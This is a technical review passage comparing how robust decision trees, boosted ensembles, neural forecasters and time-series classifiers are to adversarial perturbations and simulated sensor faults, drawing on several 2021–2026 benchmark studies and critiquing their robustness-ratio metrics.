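In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) compared six robust training methods with ordinary forests and boosted trees. They set a separate perturbation budget for each dataset, intended to make an ordinary forest lose about a tenth of its correct answers. The next table shows the median results for an ordinary forest and two of the strongest robust methods. Groot changes how the trees in a forest choose their splits, while Robust Boost changes the boosting procedure. The "attacked" columns give the percentage of examples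 that the model labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget, as computed by the exact program.

| Dataset | Forest, clean | Forest, attacked | Groot, clean | Groot, attacked | Robust Boost, clean | Robust Boost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 92 | 83 | 94 | 92 | 92 | 90 |
| Payment fraud | 77 | 10 | 77 | 76 | 78 | 78 |
| Malware | 58 | 41 | 59 | 58 | 60 | 60 |
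| Wine | 97 | 86 | 97 | 86 | 94 | 83 |
| German credit | 73 | 70 | 70 | 69 | 73 | 72 |
| Adult | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 85 |

Groot's largest gain over the ordinary forest was 66 percentage points, on payment fraud. It gained nothing on Wine and Adult, and did slightly worse on German credit. The ordinary forest for fraud lost 87% of its correct answers, far more than the intended tenth, so it must have differed from the forests that the researchers used to set the budget. They also warn that a model can seem robust by mostly predicting the most common class. A model that always gives the same label has equal clean and attacked accuracy, so Robust Boost's equal accuracies on fraud do not prove that it learned a useful rule.

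Robust training usually reduced accuracy only slightly, but it took longer. Groot took about 2 to 14 times as long to train as an ordinary forest, though never more than 3.2 seconds. Robust Boost took at least 140 times as long, and 47 minutes on the fraud data. The robust forests also took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train.

Training against one kind of perturbation can also make a classifier more vulnerable to another. Kantchelian and colleagues added adversarial examples with up to 28 changed pixels to the training data for their boosted trees. The ensemble became much harder to fool by changing a few pixels, but easier to fool when the size of the perturbation was measured by L1, L2 or L∞ distance.

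A better training algorithm might not make single trees much more robust. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2021) used solvers to compute trees with the best possible robustness on the training data, and found that faster approximate methods came close. They also calculated a limit that applies to any classifier. If two examples from different classes are so close that an attacker could move both to the same point, no classifier can label both correctly under attack.

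## Noise and sensor faults without an attacker

An exact attack on a tree ensemble finds the most damaging perturbation within a budget. Many sensors will never be attacked, but all of them pick up noise, and many drift, lose samples or stick at one value. Researchers usually test how a model handles these problems by adding them to clean signals, at random or by a fixed rule, and averaging the error over many windows. A model can have a low average error and still fail badly in the worst case.

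### Two linear models with the same response to noise

In a linear classifier with weights w, the worst perturbation of up to ε per input changes the score by ε Σ|wᵢ|. Random noise that adds ε or −ε to each input typically changes the score by ε√(Σwᵢ²), so the gap depends on how the weights are spread over the inputs.

Model A gives each of the 384 inputs in an accelerometer window a weight of size 0.1, while model B gives one input a weight of 1.96 and the rest zero. If noise randomly shifts each input up or down by ε = 0.1, either model's score typically changes by 0.196. Suppose a window scores 1 and its label changes when the score falls below zero. Noise would then change A's label less than once in a million windows and B's never. But the worst perturbation of the same size lowers A's score by 3.84 and B's by only 0.196. An attacker needs ε = 0.026 to change A's label and ε = 0.51 to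 change B's, a twentyfold difference that a noise test would not reveal.

If the lost reading is the one input that B uses, the order reverses and B is affected more than A. B's score no longer depends on the signal, while A's score loses one of 384 small contributions.

Drift and offsets can resemble either noise or an attack. An offset adds the same amount to every sample from one sensor, so its effect depends on the sum of that sensor's weights. If half of A's 128 weights for the sensor are positive and half negative, the offset doesn't change the score. If they all have the same sign, an offset of 0.1 changes the score by 1.28, as much as an attacker limited to 0.1 per sample could change it through that sensor.

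### Estimating what no sensor measures

Virtual sensing estimates a hard-to-measure quantity from other sensors' readings. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) tested it under simulated faults on nine datasets. The tasks were to estimate two kinds of air pollution, heart rate, a battery's charge, a chemical concentration in a simulated plant, tyre temperature, and the sideways speed of racing cars in three sets of recordings.

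The researchers standardised the data and corrupted one sensor channel at a time. They used ten faults: an offset, noise, two scaling errors, two kinds of drift, occasional outliers, two kinds of clipping, and a stuck sensor. Each fault had 20 levels of severity, and the largest offset was three standard deviations.

Their main measure of robustness is a model's average error over all faults, channels and severities, divided by its error on clean data. A ratio of 1 means the faults did not increase the model's average error. This ratio is in the last column of the table. The other two columns compare each model's error with that of the best model on each dataset, so a model that was best on every dataset would score 1. All figures are geometric means over the nine datasets, and lower is better.

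| Model | Clean error | Error under faults | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1.449 | 1.202 | 1.281 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1.297 | 1.162 | 1.385 |
| PatchTSMixer (dense layers) | 1.889 | 1.705 | 1.395 |
| xLSTM-Mixer (recurrent) | 1.222 | 1.209 | 1.529 |
| Transformer | 1.329 | 1.476 | 1.716 |
| ModernTCN (convolutional) | 1.027 | 1.403 | 2.112 |
| Transformer, adversarial training | 1.764 | 1.430 | 1.253 |
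| Transformer, sensor dropout | 1.687 | 1.618 | 1.482 |
| Transformer, fault pretraining | 1.601 | 1.318 | 1.272 |

Among the six models without an added defence, the boosted trees did best. XGBoost had the lowest ratio, and CatBoost had the lowest error under faults. XGBoost's lead in the ratio was statistically significant over the transformer and the convolutional network, but not over the recurrent model.

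The ratio of error with faults to error without them favors models that were inaccurate to begin with. On heart rate, faults raised the convolutional network's error from 2.4 to 5.3 beats per minute, a ratio of 2.19, and XGBoost's from 9.5 to 12.4, a ratio of 1.30. XGBoost's error under faults was more than twice the network's, despite its lower ratio.

Brandt and colleagues attribute the trees' robustness to the kind of rule they learn, but don't test which property matters. One possible reason is that a tree treats all values beyond its last threshold alike. If its highest threshold for a temperature is one standard deviation above the mean, a faulty reading of four standard deviations has the same effect as a reading of two, whereas a network's output may keep rising with the reading. The tree's thresholds would limit the damage from large faults, but would not protect it from a small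 perturbation that pushes a reading across a threshold.

The benchmark also includes what the researchers describe as a worst-case measure, the lowest severity at which any fault on any channel makes a model no better than always predicting the training average. The models did not differ significantly on this measure. XGBoost reached this point on tyre temperature at 0.05, the lowest severity tested. The disturbance may not have been slight, because a stuck sensor loses its whole signal even at that severity. The measure also picks the worst case from a short list of faults and averages the error over all test windows, whereas an attacker can choose a different perturbation for each window.

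### The price of a more robust transformer

The last three rows of the table show the same transformer after three kinds of robust training. Adversarial training used PGD examples, sensor dropout hid whole channels at random, and fault pretraining trained the network to repair corrupted signals before it learned the task. All three lowered the robustness ratio, but they raised the clean error by 33% for adversarial training, 27% for sensor dropout and 20% for fault pretraining.

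The higher clean error cancelled much of the benefit. Adversarial training lowered the error under faults by only 3%, fault pretraining lowered it by 11%, and sensor dropout raised it by 10%. For heart rate, adversarial training almost doubled the clean error, from 6.9 to 13.1 beats per minute, and raised the error under faults from 12.5 to 15.4. The ratio of error under faults to clean error improved from 1.82 to 1.18 because the clean error rose proportionally more.

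Sensor dropout worked much better when the system could detect a failed sensor and replace its readings with their training average, which is the situation that dropout training imitates. The error was then 3% above the clean level, compared with 72% for the ordinary transformer and 36% for XGBoost.

Training a network against an attacker (adversarial training) does not always help with faults. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) tested it on five kinds of network that forecast sensor values. It made the networks less sensitive to faults on air-quality and wind-turbine data, where noise and other errors in the readings did the most damage, but more sensitive on road-traffic data, where missing and stuck readings did.

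### Pretrained forecasters

In *TS-Fault*, a larger forecasting benchmark, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 336 past values from each channel and had them forecast the next 96. They used six datasets on energy, electricity load and weather, corrupted only the past values, and compared the forecasts with the true future values. Three of the models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, had been pretrained on large collections of other time series and received no further training.

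The researchers used four types of fault: a brief event displaced in time, a broken relation between channels, a change in the signal's behaviour combined with missing samples, and a sensor fault that spreads to other channels. They placed each fault where it was likely to matter, partly by measuring how much a reference model's forecast changed when they hid part of the input. This makes the test harsher than one with randomly placed faults, but the researchers did not tailor the faults to defeat each model.

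The robustness ratio here is the mean squared error on faulty inputs divided by the mean squared error on clean ones. The researchers computed it for each dataset and averaged the six results, so the last column of the next table is not the quotient of the other two.

| Model | Clean error | Error under faults | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 |
| GRU (recurrent) | 0.680 | 0.775 | 1.14 |
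| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.59 | 54.6 |
| Repeating the last value | 1.238 | 129.5 | 105.7 |
| TimeXer (transformer) | 0.537 | 87.98 | 301.2 |
| Moirai (pretrained) | 0.682 | 153.1 | 365.6 |
| Chronos (pretrained) | 0.613 | 165.6 | 512.5 |
| TimesFM (pretrained) | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555.2 |

The three pretrained models had the worst ratios of all 21. Zhao, Xu and colleagues describe all three as top-tier on clean data, but that description fits TimesFM best, since it ranked second by mean squared error, while Chronos ranked eleventh and Moirai thirteenth.

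The researchers suggest that pretrained models rely on strong assumptions about how series behave, such as regular cycles, smoothness and channels that move together. A fault that changes these patterns would then cause errors, and the model cannot adapt because it is not trained on the new series. They did not test this explanation.

Any forecaster that closely follows recent values will make large errors when those values are corrupted, and this explains much of the error here. Repeating the last value involves no learned expectations, yet its error under faults was 129.5, not far below the 153 to 166 of the pretrained models. Learned expectations may explain the pretrained models' additional error, but not most of their total error.

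The ratio also exaggerates the gap. On the electricity-load data, TimesFM's error under faults was 25% higher than the error from repeating the last value, but its ratio was 24 times as high (2,090 compared with 85) because its clean error was about a twentieth as large. Without this dataset, the pretrained models' average ratios fall to 248 for TimesFM, 231 for Chronos and 188 for Moirai. These are still the three highest, and these models also had the largest absolute increases in error. A forecaster that always predicted the same value would have a ratio of 1, so the LSTM's 1.07 means little without its clean error, which was 63% higher than N-BEATS's.

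The type of fault mattered even more than the choice of model. Displaced events and broken relations between channels raised the median error by at most 18% for any model, and at most 8% for the pretrained ones. Every increase of tenfold or more in a model's error came from a change in the signal's behaviour or a spreading fault.

Chronos-2, a newer pretrained model, had mixed results in the tests by Windmann and colleagues. Of the seven forecasters, its error grew by the largest factor on two datasets and by the second smallest on the other two. But on those two, its error on clean data was no lower than the error from simply repeating the last value.

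### Classifiers with missing samples

The virtual-sensing and TS-Fault benchmarks test models that predict numbers, not models that classify signals. Squared error has no upper limit, so a few very bad forecasts can dominate an average. A classifier's error rate cannot exceed 100%, so one that mislabels 10% of clean windows can do at most ten times worse on faulty ones. A small change in its score also leaves the label unchanged unless the window crosses a decision boundary. The rankings of forecasters may therefore not hold for classifiers.

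The closest recent comparison of classifier families covers only missing samples. In *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers on complete series from 64 UCR datasets: nearest neighbours with dynamic time warping, MiniRocket with a linear classifier, and a random forest of 500 trees that used ten summary features. They then removed 5% to 30% of the samples from the validation and test series, either at scattered points or in one block, and filled the gaps by linear interpolation.

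The same number of missing samples can do much more damage if they are consecutive than if they are scattered. In a wave with 20 samples per cycle, if only the sample at a peak is missing, a straight line between its neighbours estimates it to within 5% of the wave's amplitude. Losing 20 consecutive samples removes a whole cycle.

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues tested whether the pattern of gaps affects which classifier looks best. For each dataset, they chose the classifier with the highest balanced accuracy on the validation series. Changing the pattern of gaps in those series changed the choice in 35.5% of comparisons. Some of these changes must be due to chance, but choosing under the wrong pattern also lowered balanced accuracy on the test series by an average of 1.14 percentage points, and by 2.46 points when 30% of samples were missing. The loss was 1.84 points when the test series had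 scattered gaps and 0.44 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when they had blocks. A classifier family's rank can therefore depend on how samples go missing, even when the number missing is the same.

Other recent tests show large differences between classifiers and between faults. In *Random Controlled Differential Equations* (2025), the most accurate method on a set of multichannel classification tasks lost 2.7% when 20% of test observations were missing and 5.7% when 40% were missing. It still ranked first in both cases, while the losses of the other methods varied widely. *MicroBi-ConvLSTM* (2026) describes a small activity-recognition network whose F1 score fell by 0.13% when every fifth sample was missing, but by 86.29% when the accelerometer failed completely.

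No comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to test tree ensembles, nearest neighbours and deep networks as classifiers under noise, drift and stuck sensors together.

### From faults to attacks

An attacker who can produce every fault in a test can do at least as much damage as those faults do on average. The test can therefore give evidence that a model is weak against such an attacker, but not that it is strong. In the virtual-sensing benchmark, faults raised XGBoost's error by an average of 28% and the undefended transformer's by 72%. These averages are lower limits on the worst-case increase such an attacker could cause, and XGBoost's worst case could still be larger than the transformer's.

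Random tests can miss large differences in how classifiers respond to an attack. In the network-traffic study that ran exact attacks on trees, the four classifiers differed by only a few percentage points under random changes, but the two networks did much worse than the trees under the query attack with the same budget.

Windmann and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks computed on a particular model from their scores. The virtual-sensing and TS-Fault researchers did not report attacks on the models they ranked either, so we don't know whether XGBoost or the LSTM would keep its rank against an attacker.
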